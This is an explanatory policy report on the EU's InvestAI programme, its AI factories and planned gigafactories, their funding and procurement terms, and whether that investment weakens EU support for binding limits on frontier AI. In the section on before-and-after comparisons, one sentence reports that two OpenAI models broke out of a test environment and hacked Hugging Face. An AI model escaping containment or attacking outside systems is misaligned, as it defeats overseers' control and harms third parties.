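# The EU's AI gigafactories and InvestAI, and its willingness to limit frontier AI

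## The question, and the EU bodies that fund and regulate AI

The European Union (EU) funds the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and regulates it. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of that, €20 billion would go towards AI gigafactories, computing centres much larger than any the EU has funded before. The Commission also enforces parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The law bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, with additional duties for developers of the most powerful models.

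A government that has paid for something may become reluctant to restrict it. The question is whether the EU's public investment in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, has made it less willing to back binding limits on frontier AI than it would otherwise have been. A binding limit is a legally enforceable rule that can stop or cap the training, internal use or release of one of the most capable models. A duty to report on a model or assess its risks does not count as a binding limit.

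### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The comparison is with an EU that never made the investment, which nobody can observe. Comparing the EU before and after February 2025 is much easier, but it can make the investment's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

In 2026 the EU loosened the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The delay came after InvestAI, but InvestAI may not have caused it. Worry about Europe's competitiveness could have produced both. Some evidence for that reading comes from the mission letter that the European Commission (2024) issued to Henna Virkkunen, then its incoming technology chief, five months before InvestAI. In it the Commission's president, Ursula von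 der Leyen, told Virkkunen both to get start-ups access to supercomputers within 100 days and to help cut companies' reporting obligations by at least 25%.

It would also be a mistake to infer from an unchanged EU position that the investments had no effect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An EU with no computing centres to fill might have responded by demanding much stricter law. If so, the investments would have held back an EU that kept its position, and a before-and-after comparison would not show this effect.

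The order of events is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence would be the reasons officials gave at the time, and whether the governments with the most money in gigafactories favor looser limits on frontier AI than other governments do.

### Compute, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or computer code through the model, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Inference is the use of the trained model, which happens every time a chatbot replies. A developer pays for most training before release, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they set.

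Both consume compute. Engineers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. For the main stage of training, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is realistic for a good AI processor of 2023, ten thousand chips would finish the training in 3 million seconds, or about five weeks.

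A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model may lose that status as better ones appear. The AI Act instead sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses systemic risk. The model in the example is just above this threshold.

Compute matters to industrial policy because a company cannot train a frontier model without enough chips, however good its engineers are, and because public money can buy chips and buildings. It matters to regulators because it is far easier to measure than danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, and a site with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

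The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories, explicitly links them to frontier models. The EU already funds AI factories, which are supercomputing sites with support services for start-ups, researchers and industry. According to the regulation's preamble, even the most advanced of these will mainly develop "middle-range" models, and the next generation of frontier models will need at least three to four times as many top processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The regulation defines gigafactories to cover the whole life of "very large AI models", from development to large-scale inference.

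The EU is therefore helping to pay for places where companies could train the kind of model that a binding limit might stop. The question arises mainly because of this overlap, since subsidies for hospital software, for example, give nobody much reason to oppose a cap on frontier training.

### Who pays and who regulates

"The EU" is shorthand for several bodies, whose interests in the matter differ.

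The Commission proposes laws and runs programmes. Its AI Office, which dates to 29 May 2024 (Agence Europe, *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*), enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

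The Office also promotes AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists both an "AI Safety" unit and an "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" unit, and includes supporting international agreements on AI among the Office's tasks. According to EUbusiness, the innovation unit's original tasks included encouraging the establishment of AI factories. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

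Two other institutions turn proposals into law: the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states sit. Both had to agree to the AI Act. For the gigafactory regulation, the Council decides and Parliament only gives an opinion. Parliament backed the plan on 17 December 2025 by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on updating regulation* (2025) recorded. It also wanted any gigafactory time bought with money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to be used only for Horizon Europe projects, but a follow-up note from the European Commission (2026) lists that amendment as not taken up. Parliament has an equal say over any new law limiting frontier AI, but a weak one over the legal design of the gigafactories. It has more influence over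 the money, since the EU cannot adopt its next long-term budget without Parliament's consent.

Member states both fund and regulate AI. They co-fund the gigafactories, and the Council's regulation required them to submit their financial commitments before the call for bids could open. They also supervise most uses of AI under the AI Act, through national authorities. Many have been slow to arrange this supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight had notified the Commission of their single contact point, which was due by 2 August 2025. Governments also vote in the Council, so one that is paying for a gigafactory at home can vote on limits to what companies may train there.

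The buyer of the computing power is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), says it has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital-policy organisation Open Future, explains that private consortia finance the gigafactories, while the EU and member states promise in advance to buy computing time once the machines run. EuroHPC will not build any of the sites itself. It also has no role in enforcing the AI Act, so any conflict of interest would lie with the Commission and the national governments.

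### One commissioner for both tasks

Within the Commission, Virkkunen is responsible for both tasks. A Finnish politician and former member of the European Parliament, she has been Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy since 2024. In her mission letter, von der Leyen assigned her the AI factories and a future law to increase computing capacity, as well as implementing the "European Digital Rulebook" and securing a leading role for the EU in global AI governance. Von der Leyen did not name the AI Act in the letter, but it is part of that rulebook, and Virkkunen answers Parliament's questions about whether the AI Office can enforce it.

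Virkkunen speaks in both capacities. When the gigafactory call opened in July 2026, she called computing power on that scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", in a statement carried by w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. A month earlier, she told Axios that legislation was the Commission's "main tool" for supporting innovation, with funding second, and that Europe would need three times as many data centres in the coming years (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). She also said that the AI Act already covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and did not need updating for them.

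This arrangement is easy to overinterpret. Agence Europe's *Finland’s Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* compared her role with the earlier portfolios of Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, so the Commission was combining digital industry and digital regulation before anyone had proposed a gigafactory. Virkkunen also does not decide alone, because the commissioners adopt legislative proposals collectively. But the double portfolio does mean that a single office first weighs any trade-off between AI safety and AI infrastructure, with no separate commissioner for safety to argue against the one for infrastructure.

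Commission officials see no trade-off between funding AI and regulating it. The European Commission's *AI Act* presents the law and the AI factories as parts of one package that supports trustworthy AI.

### Where Europe stands

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. It competes with both groups but has neither the strongest model overall nor the best open-weight one.

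The EU depends on other countries for more than AI models. It relies on them for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that even the gigafactories would run on American chips. Virkkunen's answer is "technological sovereignty", which she defined in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen* as Europe's ability to make its own choices without depending on single dominant suppliers.

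A limit on frontier training today would fall mostly on foreign companies, which makes it easy for Europe to support. But the gigafactories are meant to give Europe a frontier industry of its own, and the closer they come to doing so, the more a limit would hurt European companies.

### Main events, 2024 to December 2026

- 29 May 2024: The Commission unveils the AI Office.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
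- 17 September 2024: Von der Leyen sends Virkkunen her mission letter.
- February 2025: The AI Act's first prohibitions take effect; the Commission announces InvestAI.
- 9 April 2025: The Commission launches the AI Continent Action Plan, its programme for AI infrastructure and adoption.
- 30 June 2025: Virkkunen reports 76 gigafactory proposals from 16 member states, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen welcomes “massive interest” in setting up artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*.
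- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- November 2025: The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus.
- 17 December 2025: Parliament backs the gigafactory regulation.
- 20 January 2026: The gigafactory regulation enters into force.
- 7 May 2026: Parliament and Council reach a political agreement on the AI Omnibus.
- 30 July 2026: EuroHPC opens the call for gigafactory bids, with a deadline of 12 November.
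- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
- 22 October 2026: Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports no bids so far and a new deadline of 3 December.
- 5 November 2026: EuroHPC moves the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027, in an update to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).
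- 30 November 2026: The EU's envoy for industrial AI presents a strategy to the Commission, as covered in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: The AI Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material takes effect.
- 3 December 2026: Bids for the other gigafactory lot fall due.

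## InvestAI, AI factories and gigafactories: what they are and how far they have come

InvestAI is a programme for raising money, while AI factories and AI gigafactories are computing centres. By December 2026 EuroHPC had selected 19 AI factories, several of which work with supercomputers that have been running for years. No gigafactory existed, and EuroHPC had not yet chosen anyone to build one.

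| | InvestAI | AI factory | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | An initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories | A public supercomputing centre with data, training and support staff | A much larger industrial computing centre for AI |
| Purpose | To draw private capital into European AI | To help users train and adapt mainly mid-sized models | To train, adapt and run very large models |
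| Size | Not a facility | Up to about 25,000 advanced processors | At least 75,000 or 100,000 at full size |
| Who runs it | The Commission, with the European Investment Bank | EuroHPC and public host centres | Consortia led by industry |
| Users | Not a facility | European start-ups, companies, researchers and public bodies | The same groups, plus large commercial customers, some from outside Europe |

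### The Paris announcement and the action plan

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), a new fund would finance four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 latest-generation chips, around four times as many as an AI factory had at the time. Von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and said it would let all European scientists and companies develop very large models. The comparison is generous, because CERN's member states pay for its accelerators without expecting a profit, whereas a gigafactory will need paying customers.

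The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan*, published on 9 April 2025, raised the number of planned gigafactories to as many as five and their size to more than 100,000 processors each. They would train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". That figure is hard to take literally, because 100,000 good processors from 2023 would need nearly ten years to train a 200-trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, unless the model used only a small share of its parameters at a time.

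The Commission wanted to build at this scale because it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities across many tasks, and it wanted Europe to be able to take part. People who favor binding limits on frontier AI often give the prospect of artificial general intelligence as their reason.

The plan also included a promise to make it easier for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Commission presented InvestAI as part of the Competitiveness Compass, its economic strategy of January 2025, so it was already trying to catch up economically when it announced the gigafactories. This fits the view that worry about competitiveness motivated both the spending and the looser rules.

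### The AI factories and their machines

The Commission announced the AI factories in January 2024, a year before InvestAI. EuroHPC chose seven consortia to host the first factories that December, added six in March 2025, and now has 19 factories in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). There are also 13 "antennas", national support centres without their own supercomputers, whose users work remotely on the machine of an AI factory in another country.

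Some AI factories grew out of existing scientific computing centres. The European Commission's *Summary of the 13 selected EuroHPC AI Factories* (2025) lists the LUMI AI Factory, led by CSC, the Finnish centre that operates the LUMI supercomputer. In April 2025 LUMI was the eighth most powerful supercomputer in the world, with Leonardo in Italy ninth and MareNostrum 5 in Spain eleventh. Germany has since gained JUPITER, one of Europe's first exascale systems, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 processors, close to the Commission's figure of up to 25,000 for the strongest AI factories.

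Companies, universities and public authorities can all apply for time on these shared machines, and the European Commission wanted EuroHPC to prioritise start-ups, smaller firms and selected EU research projects. Staff at the factories help start-ups and smaller firms free of charge (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The Commission names health, manufacturing, climate and finance among the fields the factories should serve. A cap on frontier training would hardly affect this work, which mostly involves smaller models.

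The network is behind schedule. In the action plan, the Commission said all selected AI factories and antennas would be fully operational and networked by the end of 2025. Four months later, EuroHPC JU was still looking for a consortium for a three-year project to develop common service standards and connect the factories' data labs. In July 2026 it described itself as overseeing the "implementation" of the 19 sites, so the number of AI factories is a poor guide to how many offer their full services.

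### How large a gigafactory has to be

A gigafactory originally meant a site with about 100,000 of the latest chips. The Council's regulation of January 2026 instead defined it as a site three to four times as powerful as the strongest AI factories. That threshold rises as the AI factories grow, so bidders needed a fixed number.

At an information session in June 2026, EuroHPC gave minimum sizes for gigafactories but warned that all details were preliminary. It measured capacity in "H100 equivalents", named after an Nvidia processor that went on sale in 2022. At full size, a medium-sized gigafactory would need at least 75,000 of these and a large one at least 100,000. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the same minimums for the call that followed, but in "advanced AI accelerators".

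The switch from counting the latest chips to counting H100 equivalents could matter more than the change in the number required. When the Commission spoke of the latest chips in Paris, the H100 was no longer among them. EuroHPC JU planned to score each type of processor by performance, so one fast chip could count as several H100s. If a newer chip scored 2.5, for instance, a medium-sized site would need 30,000 of them, equivalent to 75,000 H100s. That is under a third of the number of chips von der Leyen announced. However, bidders have a reason to exceed the minimum, because the number of chips counts towards their ranking.

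EuroHPC requires "adequate" power capacity, but its summary of the call gives no figure in megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the surrounding servers, networks and cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts. As a rough estimate, 75,000 H100s therefore need about 105 megawatts and 100,000 need about 140. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site that used them to meet the minimum would need less power.

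American companies reached this scale some time ago. Elon Musk's xAI switched on 100,000 H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. Musk's SpaceX now plans a 6-gigawatt campus in Cochise County, Arizona, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026), but still needs a county permit and a power contract. Seven gigafactories at their minimum size would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents and draw about 840 megawatts, roughly a seventh of the power planned for the Arizona campus, so the gap would be large even if SpaceX completed only part of its plan.

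The sites would still be a big step for Europe, as Stan reported that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute. The effect of a limit on frontier training would depend on where regulators set it. A cap on only the largest training runs might not affect a gigafactory of minimum size, while a lower cap could prohibit the work that the EU is supporting it to do.

### From expressions of interest to a legal basis

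With the action plan, the Commission invited companies to express interest in building a gigafactory. By the deadline of 20 June 2025, 76 respondents had proposed 60 sites and together expected to buy at least three million of the latest AI processors, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). A later Commission project page gives the number of proposals as 77. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* lists possible sites in ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain.

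The response showed that many companies were interested, but not that they had the money. The Commission described the replies as neither binding nor formal applications, so a company could propose a site without committing to buy any chips. The Commission also kept the respondents' names confidential.

EuroHPC also lacked the legal power to support gigafactories, because its founding regulation did not provide for such public-private projects. The legislative process to change this began on 15 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It was still under way on 22 October, when the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, the bank would advise bidders on how to make their projects sound enough for private lenders, and might provide some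 of the finance.

The Council adopted the new regulation, (EU) 2026/150, on 16 January 2026. The regulation added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks and requires each gigafactory consortium to be led by a coordinator that is headquartered in the EU and controlled by owners established there. Companies from outside the EU can still join a consortium, subject to security restrictions.

The regulation also made selection a joint purchase by EuroHPC and the participating countries. A government that wants to host a site promises its share of the funding in advance, but independent experts and a financial institution evaluate the bids. EuroHPC's Governing Board, which includes the Commission and the participating countries, makes the selection. In guidance issued before the call, EuroHPC said that governments were kept out of the evaluation to make the process fair and to ensure that nobody could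 attribute the choice to a member state. Attribution matters because EU law restricts the aid that governments may give to companies.

The process took longer than the Commission had planned. It had promised the official call for the last quarter of 2025, EuroHPC later gave the date as February 2026 "or later", and the call opened on 30 July.

### The call and its two lots

By then, 18 of the 27 member states had signed the joint procurement agreement, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). The nine that had not signed were the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Austria, Slovenia, Romania, Bulgaria, Malta and Cyprus. This split makes it possible to compare the two groups' views on AI limits.

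EuroHPC split the call into two lots by size. The minimums at opening come from its June presentation.

| | Lot 1: medium-sized sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026, according to Europa Press |

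A medium-sized gigafactory could therefore open with about as many processors as JUPITER has today. It would meet the regulation's definition of a gigafactory only after an expansion, and most of the EU's money for expansions depends on a budget that the member states have not yet agreed on.

A consortium may build its gigafactory on one site or on several, in one or more countries. At least one site must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents, and smaller sites can serve as antennas for backup or specialised work. Under the preliminary conditions in EuroHPC JU's presentation, the consortium's members must have built and operated AI infrastructure of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years, about a twentieth of the power that 75,000 H100s would need.

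The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to American chips. According to the same presentation, a consortium that buys American processors must comply with any restrictions the US government places on their use.

European sovereignty is one of the project's main aims, but its customers need not be European. Open Future found that the tender specifications describe the sites as "open to a global user base" and allow hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) to be anchor customers. An anchor customer commits to buying enough capacity to make a site's revenue predictable. If an American company took that role, a limit on frontier training could reduce a European gigafactory's income even if no European developer was training a frontier model there.

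Public authorities will keep some control after construction. A governance body with members from the Commission and the contributing countries would have to approve access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, major changes of ownership and significant changes to a site's strategic purpose. None of the approvals described in EuroHPC's presentation concerned how capable or dangerous a model a customer might train.

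### The moving deadlines

EuroHPC moved the original deadline of 12 November 2026 to 3 December, and on 5 November it postponed the deadline for the medium-sized lot again, to 4 February 2027. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported on 30 November that the deadline for the large sites had since moved too, to 30 December. It relied on an article by the news agency Europa Press, which attributed the new date to unnamed sources.

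Economía Digital's October report that there were no bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and a consortium arranging billions of euros of investment has little reason to submit early. In its November notice, EuroHPC JU told bidders that, for technical reasons, they should resubmit any draft or finished tenders, which does not show whether it had received any.

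EuroHPC later moved the bidding deadline for the medium-sized lot to February so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Before the call, it had told governments to make those commitments firm six weeks before bids were due. With bids due on 12 November, that meant 1 October, before many parliaments vote on the next year's budget. The February deadline gives governments until 24 December. For the large sites, Europa Press reported that the extra weeks were meant to give bidders time to prepare.

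So some governments that had signed up to buy computing time had not yet secured the money for it. They may already want a gigafactory enough to take that into account when they vote on AI rules, but they had less to lose than the announcements suggested.

### The bidders, and when the sites could open

Five companies announced a Nordic-Baltic bid for an AI gigafactory on 16 November. Their consortium, AI Gigafactory Northern, consists of the Finnish network company Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy-storage equipment. According to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026), it would link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with one in Sweden, whose location has not yet been decided. All four countries have signed the procurement agreement, but each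 must commit money for the site on its territory.

In Czechia, the broadcasting and data-centre company České Radiokomunikace intends to bid. Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 4 February, which suggests the company is aiming for a medium-sized site. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* blamed bureaucracy for delaying the Czech project.

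Spain is bidding for one of the large sites. Europa Press lists the Spanish and Catalan governments as members of the consortium, alongside Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. If the bid wins, the Spanish government will be a member of the consortium, help fund the site and buy computing time from it. If such investments make governments more reluctant to support limits on frontier AI, the effect should appear in Spain early.

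When the call opened, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the sites would start operating in mid-2028. The extensions make that date harder to meet. EuroHPC's June timetable allowed roughly two months between the bidding deadline and the first contracts, then up to 18 months to get a site running. If the consortia need all of that time, the large sites would open around September 2028 and the medium-sized ones around October. Expanding to full size could take another year, so the first medium-sized gigafactory might not reach 75,000 H100 equivalents until late 2029, five years after xAI switched on 100,000 H100s in Memphis.

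A limit on frontier training cannot interrupt work at the gigafactories until they open. But it could discourage investors, who have to decide whether to pay for one before knowing what its customers will be allowed to train.

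## What public money is at stake, and on what terms

By December 2026 the EU had budgeted €1 billion for the gigafactories but had paid none of it to operators, because EuroHPC had not yet signed a contract with any. The announced sums are much larger, from €20 billion to €200 billion, but most of that money is private or depends on future decisions. These sums are therefore a poor measure of what the EU would lose if a limit on frontier AI left the gigafactories with fewer customers.

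Money is also only one reason to want a project to succeed. Four kinds of stake are worth separating:

- A financial stake is money that its holder could lose. Most of it will belong to the companies that own a gigafactory and the banks that lend to them. A government or public bank that invests in a consortium has one too.
- A contractual stake is a promise to buy. EuroHPC will make one on the EU's behalf, and so will each government that hosts a site.
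- A political stake is the damage that a failed flagship project would do to the people who promoted it, above all von der Leyen and Virkkunen, but also national ministers who have backed a bid.
- A constituency stake belongs to the firms and regions that would gain from a gigafactory, whether or not they put money into it.

### The headline sums

Committed money is what a public body has legally pledged from a budget. Mobilised money also includes private and future sums the body hopes to attract.

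Most of InvestAI's €200 billion was pledged by private investors and companies. Von der Leyen reached that total in her Paris speech by adding €50 billion from InvestAI to €150 billion in private pledges from a separate campaign, the EU AI Champions Initiative. The €50 billion was not all new money, since the Commission said that the first funds would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe.

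In February 2025, the €20 billion for gigafactories was the size of a planned European fund. By the time the call opened in July 2026, it was the amount the Commission hoped to draw from private investors, on top of €10 billion of public money, according to Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The call totals €30 billion.

The EU would provide half of the €10 billion in public money, and participating states would provide the other half. The amounts below are based on EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) and assume that every site receives the maximum and that governments match the EU's contribution exactly.

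| | Each medium-sized site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| States, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU, expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| States, expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Total public money | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

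Only the first €1 billion, or 0.5% of InvestAI's headline figure, comes from the EU's current long-term budget, which ends in 2027.

The €30 billion is close to what the funding rules imply. The EU may cover at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, so the seven consortia would have to spend at least about €29.4 billion on infrastructure (€5 billion ÷ 0.17) to receive the full €5 billion. Private companies would need to build that much, but investors have not necessarily agreed to pay for it.

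The states' share is uncertain too, since some governments were still completing their budget procedures in November. Others may already have transferred their money. The Council of the European Union allowed governments to use grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund if they transferred the money irrevocably to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. If EuroHPC does not select the gigafactory a government supports with these grants, it keeps the money for that site or another AI or quantum project.

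### The dispute over the next EU budget

The EU's other €4 billion depends on its long-term budget for 2028–2034, which member states are still negotiating. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that in November 2026 the gigafactory plan was part of member states' dispute over how much of that budget to spend on competitiveness. Funding was on the agenda at the Dublin summit on 13 November, along with red tape and guardrails.

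All 27 governments have to agree on the EU's long-term budget, so any of the nine that stayed out of the gigafactory procurement could hold up money meant for the other 18. Two of the nine, the Netherlands and Austria, have pressed for smaller EU budgets for years.

A budget deal alone would not release the money. EuroHPC's mandate is temporary, so the EU must set up a successor. The EU must also adopt a financing decision and find the money in each year's budget, and the consortia must have met their obligations under the first contract.

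EuroHPC JU requires a "binding roadmap" to full size from each bidder, but the EU commits only to the first phase, a fifth of its possible contribution. If the EU never provides the €4 billion for later phases and no consortium expands without it, the seven sites could stay at their opening minimums, with a combined 220,000 H100 equivalents instead of 600,000.

The budget dispute also affects the incentives around AI rules. While the talks continue, supporters of the gigafactories have to persuade finance ministers that the sites will find customers, and a proposal to cap frontier training would make that harder. But the dispute also means that governments have committed much less than €10 billion to the project.

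### How the purchase model works

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need an investment of at least €4–5 billion. It wants public authorities to act only as an anchor customer, whose promise to buy makes it easier for a consortium to borrow the rest. The purchase works as follows:

1. Governments commit their money in advance. In guidance issued before the call, EuroHPC JU said that a government must pay if a site on its territory wins. If none does, it owes nothing, though it may buy computing time from a site in another country.
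2. EuroHPC signs a framework contract with each winning consortium, which sets the general terms for six and a half years. At the same time it signs a first specific contract, which fixes what the EU and the host government will buy in the first phase.
3. The consortium raises the money, buys the chips and sets up the site. It pays for the building and all the running costs. By the time of the expansion it must also have enough power for an IT load of 120 megawatts at a medium-sized site or 150 at a large one.
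4. Once the site has passed a technical audit and opened, the public payments begin and continue for five years. Under the preliminary terms that EuroHPC JU presented in June, the consortium sends a bill every quarter for the services it delivered in that quarter.
5. If money from the next budget becomes available, EuroHPC signs further contracts and the consortium expands the site.

For the 17% cap, computing infrastructure covers chips, memory, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and power systems, and software. It excludes the building and general utilities.

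At medium-sized sites, half of the chip time that public buyers purchase in the first contract is for development platforms, where researchers and engineers can train and adapt models. The other half is for ready-made AI services, such as access to existing models or tools for translation and document analysis. EuroHPC intends these services mainly for public administrations and smaller companies. At large sites the split is 60 to 40. A cap on frontier training would leave nearly all of the ready-made services unaffected.

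Some public computing time could still go to frontier models. The regulation lets EuroHPC give part of the EU's time for free to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and win an EU-wide competition. EuroHPC also asks consortia to provide a single large block of computing power, where possible, when a public buyer needs it to train a large model. A strict enough limit on frontier AI would prevent the EU from using its time for this, although it could give the time to other users.

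The regulation also lets the EU give a gigafactory a direct capital grant. EuroHPC would then pay up to 17% of the infrastructure cost up front and own a corresponding share of the machines for at least five years. In draft slides from 2025, EuroHPC favoured this option, proposing grants of up to 35% of the cost from the EU and the states together, with guaranteed purchases as an alternative. Its later guidance would have let each bidder choose between the two, but the final call offers only guaranteed purchases.

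The total public share barely changed, from 35% to 34%, but the EU now bears less of the risk. With the purchase, it pays nothing until the site runs, whereas with a grant it would pay before the site had done any work and would own chips that lose value every year.

### What a limit would cost, and whom

A medium-sized gigafactory might have computing infrastructure that costs €3 billion at full size. The EU could contribute up to 17% of that, or €510 million, but its contribution to a medium-sized site is capped at €500 million. The host government would add another €500 million, so public authorities would buy €1 billion of computing services, or about €200 million a year over five years. That total is a third of the infrastructure cost. Only €200 million of the €1 billion is firm, because the rest is for the expansion.

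Suppose that the building, electricity and staff cost another €1.5 billion over those five years and that the chips are worthless at the end. The consortium then needs €4.5 billion to break even. It expects €1 billion from public buyers and €4 billion from private customers, which would give it a profit of €500 million.

Suppose the EU caps frontier training and private sales fall by 30%, to €2.8 billion. The consortium would then take in €3.8 billion and lose €700 million. These figures are invented and ignore the electricity that idle chips would save.

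The owners bear that loss first. If they put in €1 billion of their own money and borrowed the rest, they would lose 70% of their investment. If private sales fell by half instead, the consortium would lose €1.5 billion. The owners would lose their full €1 billion, and their lenders would lose €500 million.

The public buyers would still pay €1 billion and get the services they ordered, so their main loss would be from overpaying. If the market price of computing time fell by a fifth after the limit, they could have bought the same services for €800 million. They could avoid some of that loss by negotiating well at the start, and EuroHPC expects large discounts in return for its long commitment. They would also benefit from the lower market price on any computing time they bought later.

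A bankruptcy would hurt the public buyers more, because hospitals, universities and start-ups might lose services they had come to rely on. But under the June terms, the consortium could bill only for computing time it had delivered. If the EU had given a grant instead, it would already have spent its €500 million and would be left with a sixth of the machines in a falling market.

So the purchase model gives the EU, as a buyer, little financial reason to oppose a cap on frontier training. The example also shows how the owners could lose less money from a cap than they might fear, because a consortium can sell idle training capacity for inference. The loss depends on how much of that capacity other customers buy and at what price.

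Some governments will be more exposed because they do more than buy. Spain's government is a member of the consortium bidding for a Spanish site, so it could lose money as an investor as well as overpay as a customer. The European Investment Bank could share the losses if it lends to a gigafactory. Governments may also want to contribute more than the EU does, which EuroHPC allows only if the extra money complies with EU state aid rules. A government that had promoted a site for years might rescue it even if it had no legal duty to.

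### Who would gain from a gigafactory

Some of the stakes are political and do not depend on a signed contract. In her State of the Union speech of September 2025, quoted by Open Future, von der Leyen said that the EU was "massively investing" in gigafactories. She said this more than two years before any payment to an operator could fall due. If the project collapsed now, she would have to explain the failure, even though the EU would keep most of its money.

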